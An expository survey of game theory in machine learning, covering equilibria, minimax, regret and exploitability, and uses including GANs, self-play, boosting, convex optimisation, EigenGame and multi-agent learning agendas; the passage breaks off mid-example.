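# Game theory in machine learning: one research programme or several, and where the analogy fails

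## What a game is, and the ways machine learning uses one

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* dates its first general formulation to a 1944 book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and economists, political scientists and biologists have used it ever since. Machine learning builds programs by fitting them to data or experience, and its researchers have borrowed game theory's vocabulary for many purposes, including generating images, defending classifiers against tampering, playing poker, training chatbots on human preferences and explaining a model's output.

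The encyclopedia illustrates the subject with a traveller who must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second has falling rocks that make it fatal one time in ten, and the third has cobras that make it fatal one time in five. A traveller alone need only compare these risks, because they don't depend on what the traveller plans to do. The problem becomes a game when an armed pursuer on the far bank must pick one bridge to watch. The safe bridge is the obvious place to wait, so it stops being safe, and the pursuer can also work out any reason the traveller finds for preferring another bridge.

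A player need not be a person. Many theorists want game theory to cover bees, firms and countries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that calling an action "chosen" means only that another action was available, not that the player deliberated. A neural network can therefore be a player, even if we don't attribute aims to it, as long as it has alternative actions and some process, such as training, tends to select those with higher payoffs.

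### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Nash gave essentially this definition in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* in 1950, for games in which each player has finitely many strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, which in chess means a reply to every position that might arise. Even a simple board game therefore has an enormous number of strategies.

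In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-handed poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game the players' interests may partly agree. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which police offer two suspects the same terms. Each serves five years if both confess and two if both refuse. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years when they could have served two. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where no outcome is worse for both players than another.

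Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through in full. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Game theorists call settling on one fixed move a pure strategy. A player who does this scores −1 in every round, the worst possible result, against an opponent who notices and, for example, plays paper against constant rock.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors picks each move with probability one third. An opponent who plays rock then wins, loses and draws a third of the time each, for an average payoff of zero. Paper, scissors and any mixture of the three also average zero, so the opponent can't gain an advantage even by knowing the exact probabilities.

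A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against the other players' given strategies. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times over 100 rounds. If those frequencies persist, scissors wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 25, for an average of 0.35 a round. Paper averages 0.10 and rock loses 0.45, so scissors is the best response. The uniform mixture is safe because it averages zero against every opponent, but here it earns 0.35 a round less than scissors.

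A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because after any pair of moves at least one player would rather have played something else. It has one in mixed strategies, where each player chooses every move with equal probability. *Tutorial 9* (Bae, 2022), a lecture on games for students of neural networks, states that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed, though finding one can be computationally infeasible outside the zero-sum case.

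An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to confess, though both would do better if they stayed silent. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. In a game that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hi-lo, two players get 10 each if both pick their first option, 1 each if both pick their second, and nothing if they fail to match. Matching on either option is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect the better one. For this reason, game theorists use several solution concepts, which are definitions of what counts as solving a game. Nash equilibrium is one of them.

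### The minimax theorem

Two-player zero-sum games avoid most of these problems because of a theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928. One player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so a single function $f(x, y)$ describes the whole game. One player chooses $x$ to minimize $f$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it, so choosing $x$ well against such an opponent is a min-max problem.

Moving second, with knowledge of the other side's choice, can never hurt. In rock-paper-scissors with pure strategies it decides everything, because whoever shows a move first loses. Von Neumann proved that in a game with finitely many pure strategies this advantage vanishes once both sides may mix:

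$$\min_x \max_y f(x, y) = \max_y \min_x f(x, y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ now range over mixed strategies and $f$ is the average payoff. In the plain-language version of *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021), the order of play does not affect what each player can guarantee. The common number is the value of the game, which for rock-paper-scissors is zero. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, a textbook on learning from data that arrive one round at a time, draws the practical consequence: a player at equilibrium could announce the strategy in advance and lose nothing on average. The announcement has to be of the probabilities. Announcing the move that the dice have picked is as ruinous as ever.

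Mixing works because it makes the average payoff linear in each player's probabilities. Maurice Sion extended the minimax theorem in 1958 to payoffs that are not linear. The version in Orabona's textbook requires a continuous function on closed and bounded sets without holes or dents, and the function must be convex in the minimiser's variable and concave in the maximiser's. Convex means roughly bowl-shaped, and concave means the same shape upside down. The bowl shape means the minimiser can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall.

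Orabona's example of what happens without this condition is $f(x, y) = (x - y)^2$, with both variables between −1 and 1. The minimiser tries to match the maximiser's number, and the maximiser tries to move away from the minimiser's. If the minimiser commits first, the best choice is 0, and the maximiser replies with 1 or −1 for a payoff of 1. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser copies the number and the payoff is 0. The two sides of the equation therefore differ, and no pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium. The function is convex in both variables, but the theorem requires it to be concave in $y$. Randomising makes the two sides equal here too. If the maximiser picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average payoff is $x^2 + 1$, which is never below 1, and the value of the game becomes 1 whoever goes first.

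Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, because their performance is neither convex nor concave in their parameters. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for two networks that each use a single configuration of those parameters.

### Moving first

Bae points out that Nash equilibrium assumes the players act simultaneously and independently. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. A game counts as simultaneous if no player knows the others' choices when making their own, so two firms that fix their advertising plans in secret are playing a simultaneous game even if they do so months apart.

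In general-sum games, commitment can change the result. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players each have two options. If the first player chooses A, the payoffs to the first and second players are 10 and 0 or 5 and 2, depending on the second player's reply. If the first player chooses B, they are 10 and 1 or 2 and 0. A second player who sees A will choose the reply that gives them 2, which leaves the first player with 5. A second player who sees B will choose the reply that gives them 1, which gives the first player 10. A first player who can commit visibly should therefore choose B, even though A gives them at least as much against either reply and more against one. Anyone who publishes a rule and then lets others react to it is in the first player's position.

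### Learning to play

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one by gradient descent, a developer chooses a loss, which is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. The developer then repeatedly computes the direction in which small changes to the weights would lower the loss fastest and takes a small step in that direction.

In a game between two networks, each network's loss depends on the other's weights, which are also changing. The most direct method is gradient descent-ascent, in which one side of a min-max problem takes small gradient steps down and the other takes small gradient steps up. If the method converges, it reaches a stationary point, where neither side can improve to first order by making a small change to its own variables. This is weaker than equilibrium, since a large change might still improve that side's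 result.

Researchers measure success at learning a game in two main ways. Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. If the player used strategies $x_1, \dots, x_T$ over $T$ rounds against $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $u$ is the player's payoff, then

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x, y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t).$$

Always playing scissors would have earned 35 points against the opponent who played 25 rocks, 60 papers and 15 scissors, so a player who broke even has a regret of 35. Orabona calls an algorithm "no-regret" when its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round approaches zero. The definition assumes nothing about how the opponent picks moves, so it covers any opponent, even one who is trying to make the learner fail.

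Exploitability is how much a policy loses to an opponent who plays a best response to it. A policy is a rule that picks an action from what the player can observe. Unlike regret, which is calculated from what opponents actually did, exploitability is based on the worst they could do. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it for two-player zero-sum games as the opponent's best-response payoff minus what the opponent would get at equilibrium. On that measure, always playing rock scores 1, the 25-60-15 player scores 0.35 and the uniform mixture scores 0. Definitions vary, so figures from two papers are comparable only if the papers share one. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes one policy for each player and averages what each player could gain by deviating alone. A match between an always-rock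 player and a uniform one scores one half by that rule, because only the uniform player has anything to gain.

Self-play means training a policy against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fits the existing methods into one scheme. The developer keeps a population of policies, trains a new policy against opponents drawn from it, adds the result to the population, measures how the members fare against one another, and revises the rule for drawing opponents. This rule can determine whether training improves the policy. In a game where strength is transitive, so that beating a player means beating everyone that player beats, training against the latest version alone can produce steady improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, which is not transitive, a learner that always trains against its last version moves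 from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its predecessor every time without becoming any harder to exploit.

### Eight uses

Most uses of game theory in machine learning are non-cooperative. Each player has a strategy and a payoff, and the question is what happens when each pursues its own payoff. Feature attribution, which divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs, uses cooperative game theory instead. A cooperative game specifies what every possible group of players could produce together, and the problem is how to divide the total among them. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each player the average of what that player adds on joining, taken over every order in which the group could assemble. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes it as the unique fair division rule for such games and as central to feature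 attribution today.

The solution concept can vary even within one use. The survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) cites both a Nash and a Stackelberg version of training on human feedback, so the table gives only the usual formulation of each use. The last column shows whether any player could adopt a strategy other than the one the designer's procedure assigns to it, as the pursuer at the river could and the falling rocks could not.

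| Use | Players | Payoffs | Solution concept | Is any player free to deviate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | A generator that produces artificial samples; a discriminator that tries to tell them from real data | The discriminator gains by classifying correctly; in the basic version the generator gets the exact opposite | Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game | No; one developer's training procedure moves both |
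| Training against input attacks | A model; an attacker who makes small changes to its inputs | The attacker gains whatever loss the model suffers | Min-max problem in which the attacker moves second | Not in training, where the attacker is a subroutine; yes once real attackers have access |
| Self-play in real games | A policy and its opponents, which in training are copies or earlier versions | The score of the game, usually zero-sum | Nash equilibrium, or low exploitability | Yes, once outside opponents sit down to play |
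| Mixed-interest multi-agent learning | Several learning agents, each with its own reward | General-sum | In dispute; often Nash equilibrium | Yes, if different parties control the agents |
| Preference training | Two language-model policies that answer the same prompt | How often a judge of human preference favours one answer over the other | Nash equilibrium; Stackelberg in some versions | No; the developer controls both |
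| Debate and proof games | Two debaters before a judge, or a prover and a verifier | The verdict; zero-sum between debaters | Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium | Partly; the rules leave the content of arguments open |
| Strategic classification | An institution that publishes a decision rule; people who adapt to it | Accuracy for the institution; for each person, a favourable decision minus the cost of adapting | Stackelberg equilibrium | Yes; the people choose for themselves |
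| Feature attribution | The input features of a model | Shares of the model's output | Shapley value | No; a feature has no alternatives to choose from |

Bae's list of games in machine learning even includes principal component analysis, a century-old statistical method for summarising data that textbooks normally present without players. Researchers disagree about whether all these uses amount to one research programme, several, or often just a way of speaking. On the one-programme view, the shared mathematics of payoffs, best responses and regret makes them a single field, in which a theorem about one use can be applied to others. On the several-programmes view, the uses address different questions and need different tests of success, much as Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager argued when they divided multi-agent learning into separate agendas. On the optimisation view, the game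 often only re-describes the problem of minimising some function, and talk of players can suggest choices and conflicts of interest where there are none.

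## The case for one research programme

Constantinos Daskalakis, a computer scientist at MIT, began by studying the equilibria of games that interest economists and later turned to deep learning. He told Bhatia and Rashtchian (2021, *ALT Highlights*) that deep learning had succeeded mainly in problems with a single learner, and that he expected the next problems to involve several. His lecture slides, *Game Theory & Machine Learning*, put generative adversarial networks, training against attacks, Go, poker, autonomous driving and the design of economic policy into one formal setting. Each player $i$ of $n$ chooses a long vector $x_i$, such as the weights of a network, to maximise a payoff $u_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ that depends on everyone's choice. Slides by Zheng, one of Daskalakis's co-authors, add the alignment of language models with human preferences, described as "implicitly" a game (*Efficient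 Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation in Non-Concave Games*). Of the eight uses in the table above, only feature attribution clearly falls outside this setting, because input features do not make choices.

In his slides, Daskalakis leaves open whether deep learning with several players has any generic optimisation framework, and warns that game theory's usual guarantees can fail when the players are neural networks. *Game Theory, Optimization and Multi-Agent Learning*, a programme statement from Archimedes, a research institute he belongs to, also acknowledges that classical game theory falls short in modern applications. Daskalakis also expects these problems to need more domain knowledge than single-learner problems did. Bhatia and Rashtchian's examples are AlphaGo, a Go program that searches a tree of possible moves, and Libratus, a poker program that uses counterfactual regret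 minimisation. On this account, the uses share their foundations, but their working methods may differ.

### Differentiable games

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that a growing number of models don't minimise a single objective. Generative adversarial networks are the best-known example. Others include agents that learn from curiosity and networks in which one part learns to predict the training signal for another. Developers in effect train such models "via games played by cooperating and competing modules".

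Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, a longer version of the work, define the general object. In a differentiable game, player $i$ controls a vector of parameters $w_i$ and tries to lower a loss $\ell_i(w_1, \dots, w_n)$. The losses must be smooth enough to differentiate twice, and that is all. They needn't be convex, and the parameters needn't be probabilities. If every player takes a gradient step at once, the game as a whole moves against the vector

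$$\xi = (\nabla_{w_1} \ell_1, \dots, \nabla_{w_n} \ell_n).$$

With one player, $\xi$ is the ordinary gradient, but with several it is usually not the gradient of any single function. The standard reason for expecting gradient descent to converge then no longer applies.

The matrix of derivatives of $\xi$, like any square matrix, splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and simultaneous gradient descent amounts to gradient descent on one shared function. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations physicists use for orbits. In a Hamiltonian game, simultaneous gradient descent with infinitesimal steps leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2$ unchanged.

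Two small games illustrate the difference. In both, one player controls the number $x$ and the other controls the number $y$. If both players have the loss $xy$, then $\xi = (y, x)$ and this is a potential game with $xy$ as the shared function. If the second player's loss is $-xy$ instead, then $\xi = (y, -x)$ and the game is Hamiltonian, so the players circle the equilibrium at $(0, 0)$ and never approach it. Most games combine potential and Hamiltonian dynamics.

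This classification divides games differently from the one in the previous section. When the first player's loss is $x^2 + y^2$ and the second player's is $-(x^2 + y^2)$, the game is zero-sum, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it is also a potential game, with $x^2 - y^2$ as the shared function. So we can't tell from opposed payoffs alone whether a problem behaves differently from optimisation.

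The definition is broad, and Letcher and colleagues make correspondingly modest claims. They say that Nash equilibria are not guaranteed to exist in these games and that finding global ones is unrealistic for networks trained by gradients. They aim instead for stable fixed points, and they test their own method, which corrects $\xi$ using its antisymmetric part, in what they call basic experiments. Research on the setting continues with methods such as *MultiLRSGA* (2026), designed for games with many players.

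### From low regret to equilibrium

The one-programme view needs more support than a shared definition. Its best support is a theorem about zero-sum games: if both players have low average regret, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game*, Wang, Abernethy and Levy (2021) trace the idea to David Blackwell and James Hannan in the 1950s and credit Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire with popularising it in 1996.

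The proof is short. As before, the minimiser chooses $x$, the maximiser chooses $y$ and the payoff is $f(x, y)$. They play $T$ rounds with strategies $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Write $a$ for the minimiser's average regret and $b$ for the maximiser's:

$$a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, y_t) - \min_x \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x, y_t),$$

$$b = \max_y \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, y) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, y_t).$$

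What the players actually scored appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It cancels when we add the two lines:

$$\max_y \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t, y) - \min_x \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x, y_t) = a + b.$$

Now let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the players' average strategies over the $T$ rounds. With mixed strategies, $f$ is linear in each player's probabilities, so the average payoff of $x_1, \dots, x_T$ against a fixed $y$ equals the payoff of $\bar{x}$ against $y$. The same holds for $\bar{y}$, and therefore

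$$\max_y f(\bar{x}, y) - \min_x f(x, \bar{y}) = a + b.$$

The payoff $f(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$ lies between the two terms on the left. The first term minus the payoff is the most the maximiser could gain by deviating from $\bar{y}$, and the payoff minus the second term is the most the minimiser could gain by deviating from $\bar{x}$. Both gains are nonnegative and sum to $a + b$, so neither player can gain more than $a + b$ by deviating alone. If $f$ is convex in $x$ and concave in $y$ but not linear, the last equation becomes an upper bound of $a + b$, and the conclusion still holds.

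The same line proves the minimax theorem. The smallest value of $\max_y f(x, y)$ is at most its value at $\bar{x}$, and the largest value of $\min_x f(x, y)$ is at least its value at $\bar{y}$. So $\min_x \max_y f$ exceeds $\max_y \min_x f$ by at most $a + b$. It is also never smaller, so the two must be equal if the players have algorithms that push average regret towards zero.

Such algorithms exist. Multiplicative weights is the standard one for a player with $N$ actions. The player gives every action a weight of 1 and in each round picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After the round, the player multiplies the weight of each action by $e^{\eta g}$, where $g$ is what that action would have earned and $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The sum of the weights links the player's earnings to those of the best action:

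- The sum starts at $N$. After $T$ rounds it is at least $e^{\eta G}$, where $G$ is the total that the best single action would have earned.
- In a round where the player's expected payoff is $p$, the sum grows by a factor of at most $e^{\eta p + \eta^2/8}$. This is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities.
- If $P$ is the player's total expected payoff, then $\eta G \le \ln N + \eta P + T\eta^2/8$, and so the regret $G - P$ is at most $\ln N/\eta + \eta T/8$.

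The bound is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, where the average regret is at most $\sqrt{\ln N / (2T)}$.

Suppose two players use multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with a win worth 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. The best step size is about 0.03, so even a winning move gains only 3% in weight per round. Each player's average regret is at most $\sqrt{1.0986 / 20{,}000}$, or about 0.0074, so the average strategies are within about 0.015 of equilibrium. The regret bound grows slowly with the number of actions, because it depends on the square root of their logarithm, and a million actions instead of three would raise it only to about 0.026. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds, although optimistic methods, in which a player also guesses the next round, do better.

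The proof does not depend on what the players are. They can be poker programs, halves of an algorithm or sets of weights on training data, and this generality is the main strength of the one-programme view. The proof does depend on the payoff's shape, and it applies to strategies averaged over all rounds, so those of the final round may be far from equilibrium. It also needs a zero-sum game. In other games, low regret leads to a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution over everyone's strategies from which no player would gain by switching in advance to one fixed strategy. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, note that standard no-regret methods reach it efficiently when each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, but that this does not hold for strategies built from deep networks.

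### Boosting

Boosting combines many crude classifiers, such as a spam rule that checks for a single word, into an accurate one. Suppose that for any weighting of the training examples, a procedure called a weak learner can find a classifier whose weighted accuracy is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma$, where $\gamma > 0$ may be small. Freund and Schapire (1996) showed in *Game Theory, On-Line Prediction and Boosting* that boosting then follows from an algorithm for playing repeated games.

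One player picks a training example and the other picks a rule. The second player earns 1 if the rule classifies the example correctly and 0 otherwise. By assumption, for every mixture of examples some rule earns at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma$. The minimax theorem then implies that some single mixture of rules earns at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma$ against every example. On each example, more than half the weight in that mixture belongs to rules that are right, so a weighted vote of the rules classifies the whole training set correctly.

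Playing the game repeatedly also finds the vote. The player who picks examples uses multiplicative weights, which shifts weight towards examples that recent rules got wrong, and the weak learner responds to each new weighting with a rule. With $m$ examples, the regret bound guarantees that after $T$ rounds at least a fraction $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma - \sqrt{\ln m / (2T)}$ of the rules classify any given example correctly. For 10,000 examples and rules that are right 60% of the time, 461 rounds are enough for a simple majority vote to classify every example correctly. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, is a special case of this kind of repeated play.

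Freund and Schapire found a second use for the same algorithm in on-line prediction, where examples arrive one at a time and a learner must predict each label by weighing the advice of many rules. This problem corresponds to playing the game with the roles exchanged, so the algorithm spreads its weight over rules instead of examples. The same analysis covers both uses, although the two problems look quite different.

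The result so far concerns only the training examples, and users care about new ones. *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* uses the game formulation to derive a bound on errors outside the training set. It also treats a family of methods that includes AdaBoost as algorithms for finding good strategies, and uses the minimax theorem to prove that they converge.

### Convex optimisation with two players

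Jacob Abernethy, who co-wrote the Fenchel-game paper, works in the opposite direction, adding players to problems that have none. In *Building Algorithms by Playing Games*, Abernethy (2018) describes a popular trick for solving "certain types of optimization problems". One writes the objective as a zero-sum game, has two learning algorithms play it against each other, and reads the solution off their play. *Smooth Games in Machine Learning Beyond GANs*, a NeurIPS abstract for another workshop talk, goes further, listing reinforcement learning, robust learning and several standard statistical tasks as problems that reduce to min-max form.

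Wang and colleagues carry out the recipe for minimising a convex function $f$. The game's payoff is

$$g(x, y) = \langle x, y \rangle - f^*(y), \qquad f^*(y) = \max_x \, \langle x, y \rangle - f(x),$$

where $\langle x, y \rangle$ is the inner product, which for single numbers is just $x$ times $y$. The function $f^*$ is the Fenchel conjugate of $f$, and it gives the game its name. One player chooses a point $x$ to minimise $g$ and the other chooses a slope $y$ to maximise it.

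For $f(x) = x^2/2$, the conjugate is $y^2/2$ and the payoff is $g(x, y) = xy - y^2/2$. Against a given $x$, the slope player does best with $y = x$, the slope of $f$ at $x$, which makes the payoff $x^2/2 = f(x)$. For every differentiable convex $f$, the best response to $x$ is likewise the gradient of $f$ at $x$, and the resulting payoff is $f(x)$. Minimising $g$ against a best-responding opponent is therefore the same as minimising $f$.

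Suppose the slope player always sees the current point $x_t$ and best responds with the gradient there. The other player's loss is $\langle x, y_t \rangle$ minus a constant, so a small step to reduce it gives $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t$, which is ordinary gradient descent. The regret theorem then proves convergence. Because the slope player moves second and has no regret, the value of $f$ at the average of $x_1, \dots, x_T$ exceeds its minimum by at most the other player's average regret. Different choices for the two players give other textbook methods, as the table shows.

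| Method | How the slope player moves | How the point player moves | Error after $T$ rounds shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with averaging | Best response to the current point | Small gradient step | $1/\sqrt{T}$, or $1/T$ if $f$ is smooth |
| Frank–Wolfe method | Whatever would have done best over all past rounds | Best response to the current slope | $1/T$ for smooth $f$ |
| Nesterov's accelerated method | Whatever would have done best over past rounds plus a guess at the next | Small step that takes the current slope into account | $1/T^2$ for smooth $f$ |

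Nesterov's method is known for being hard to motivate, so deriving its rate by adding two regret bounds is a real achievement. Wang and colleagues also derive several new methods. But their analysis covers only convex functions, which excludes the training of neural networks, and people who minimise convex functions in practice don't face an opponent. Ideas have also moved from optimisation to games. Wang and colleagues note that mirror prox and dual extrapolation, two methods from classical optimisation, achieved an error of order $1/T$ on min-max problems before regret-based methods did. A supporter of one programme would expect ideas to move in both directions, but so would someone who thought the game was just optimisation.

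### Principal components as an equilibrium

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the data points, centred on zero, and $M = X^\top X$, the components are the eigenvectors of $M$, the directions that $M$ stretches without turning. The eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *EigenGame*, assign each component to a player. Player $i$ chooses a vector $v_i$ of length 1 to maximise

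$$u_i = v_i^\top M v_i - \sum_{j < i} \frac{(v_i^\top M v_j)^2}{v_j^\top M v_j}.$$

Each player's payoff is a reward for capturing variance minus a penalty for overlap with higher-ranked players. Lower-ranked players don't affect it. If the $k$ largest eigenvalues are positive and distinct, the top $k$ principal components are the game's only strict Nash equilibrium, apart from the sign of each vector.

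In two dimensions, suppose $M$ stretches the horizontal direction by 3 and the vertical direction by 1. Player 1 gets its highest payoff, 3, by pointing horizontally. If player 2 then points at an angle $\theta$ from the horizontal, its variance term is $3\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta$ and its penalty is $3\cos^2\theta$, so its payoff is $\sin^2\theta$. Player 2 therefore does best by pointing vertically, which gives it a payoff of 1, the second eigenvalue.

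Gemp and colleagues prefer a game to a single objective because separate payoffs can build in the ranking of the vectors. Maximising the total variance doesn't rank them, since in two dimensions any two perpendicular vectors capture all of it. Subtracting the overlaps from the total would penalise the first vector for overlapping with the last, when the first should capture the greatest variance regardless of the others.

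The ranking also makes the game unusually easy to solve, because each player's problem depends only on the players ranked above it. The game reduces to $k$ ordinary maximisation problems that can be solved in order, and the convergence proof in *EigenGame* follows that order. EigenGame and boosting both use the ideas of best response and equilibrium, but EigenGame doesn't use the regret theorem that boosting relies on, since its game isn't zero-sum and its strategies lie on a sphere.

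The practical benefit was parallel computing, because each player can run on its own chip. In *EigenGame Unloaded*, Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues (2021) removed a bias that had kept the first version from gaining anything when more chips shared the data. On 14 billion data points, the new version found 256 components in 2 hours 45 minutes on 32 chips. To remove the bias, they stopped following the gradient of the original payoff. They designed the new update rule first, worked out a matching payoff afterwards, and wrote that they would have been unlikely to arrive at that payoff otherwise. The rule also resembles one from 1989 that its inventor modelled on learning in the brain, with no payoff in mind, so the game was a fruitful way to arrive at the method but evidently not the only one.

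### Learners translated into games

*From open learners to open games* (Hedges, 2019) compares the two fields at their most abstract, using category theory, the mathematics of how things fit together. In the paper, a learner has parameters, a function from inputs to outputs, a rule for updating the parameters after seeing a correct answer, and a rule for passing a training signal back to earlier stages. A game has strategies, a way of playing them, a best-response relation, and a rule for passing payoffs back to earlier players.

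Hedges proves that one can translate every such learner into a game. The translation respects composition, so joining two layers of a network and then translating gives the same game as translating each layer and then joining the results. Different learners also translate into different games. Roughly, each parameter becomes a player whose best response is the parameter's value after the next update.

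Not every game arises in this way, because players and learners receive different information. A player's situation includes a function that gives the payoff of every possible outcome, including the outcomes of choices the player didn't make, while a learner sees one correct answer. Hedges suggests that this is the only important difference between the two fields in their elementary forms.

The distinction matters for the regret theorem. After each round, multiplicative weights as described above needs the payoff that every action would have earned, which is the kind of information a player has. Variants that use only the chosen action's payoff can reach the same regret, but they need more rounds.

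Hedges's result supports a single programme less strongly than it may seem to. It covers only supervised networks without feedback, and the "best response" in the translated game is just a relabelled update, which needn't be the best choice by any measure. He leaves generative adversarial networks as an open question. He also tried one experiment in the other direction, using a standard model of two firms that choose how much to produce and replacing each firm's best response with one step of gradient descent. Repeated play converged rapidly to the market equilibrium, though he notes that this isn't formally an instance of his translation.

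### What should transfer

If game theory in machine learning is one research programme, results and methods should transfer from one use to another with little change. They already do among boosting, on-line prediction and convex optimisation, but in all three the payoffs are linear or convex-concave, as the theorem requires. The harder cases involve neural networks, mixed interests or real opponents.

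If game theory in machine learning is one research programme, results from one use should carry over to others, a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. Optimistic gradient methods, which theorists analysed on simple zero-sum games, should stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks. Counterfactual regret minimisation and magnetic mirror descent, two methods for solving games, should produce programs that are hard to beat at real games, and versions of them should help to train language models on human preferences. Where theorists prove that an equilibrium is hard to compute, developers should also run into trouble in practice. Closeness to equilibrium should be a sign of success in every use, whether the product is a poker strategy, a generated image or a winning argument.

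## The case for several research programmes

Researchers in multi-agent learning, the study of agents that learn among other learners, usually judged success by closeness to equilibrium when three Stanford computer scientists, Shoham, Powers and Grenager, questioned that test. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2003), they wrote that the field's "fundamental flaw" was a lack of clarity about the problems it addressed, and they named four problems that they considered well defined. Their *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006) was milder in tone and listed five. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published that article in 2007 with a set of replies.

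Shoham and colleagues complained that researchers pursued several different goals and often left them "implicit and conflated", which made results hard to compare. A typical paper defined a learning rule and proved that if all players used it, their play would converge to a Nash equilibrium of the game they were repeating. Shoham and colleagues questioned why this was a worthwhile goal. Such a proof concerns where play ends up, while a player presumably cares about payoffs, and it leaves open what happens when the opponent learns in some other way. There were also practical problems. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience, had carried over well to zero-sum games and to games where all players share one payoff, but less well to general-sum games where the players' actions determine which game they face next.

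### Five agendas

Shoham and colleagues proposed that every piece of work should declare which question it is trying to answer. They could make sense of five:

- The computational agenda uses learning as a way to calculate something about a game, such as an equilibrium. A method succeeds if it finds the answer at reasonable cost. The classic example is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player best responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. After seeing rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper, a player assumes 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and so plays paper.
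- The descriptive agenda asks how people, animals or organisations learn when others are learning too. A model succeeds if it agrees with their behaviour, which researchers usually observe in laboratory experiments.
- The normative agenda asks which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. Players choose a whole learning rule instead of a move, and the test is whether anyone would gain by switching to another rule. One could ask this about fictitious play and Q-learning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Shoham and colleagues knew of only one paper that took this approach.
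- The prescriptive, cooperative agenda asks how the members of a team should learn when they share a payoff and no central controller directs them. Success means a high payoff for the team at a low cost in computation, communication and time. Equilibrium rarely matters here, because the agents "have no freedom to deviate from the prescribed algorithm".
- The prescriptive, non-cooperative agenda asks how one agent should act to earn a high reward among others who may be learning. The researcher has to say which opponents the agent is likely to meet. Powers and Shoham, for example, required an algorithm to earn nearly the most possible against a chosen class of opponents, to earn nearly what it could guarantee itself against anyone else, and to do well against copies of itself.

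Convergence to equilibrium directly measures success only in the computational agenda. It may also be useful in the others, but researchers need to explain why.

### Teaching an opponent

A small game shows how the tests can conflict. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

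Down earns the row player one point more than Up whatever the column player does. Down therefore dominates Up, and the row player has no reason to play Up in a single round. The column player's best response to Down is Left, so the only equilibrium is Down and Left, with payoffs of 2 and 1.

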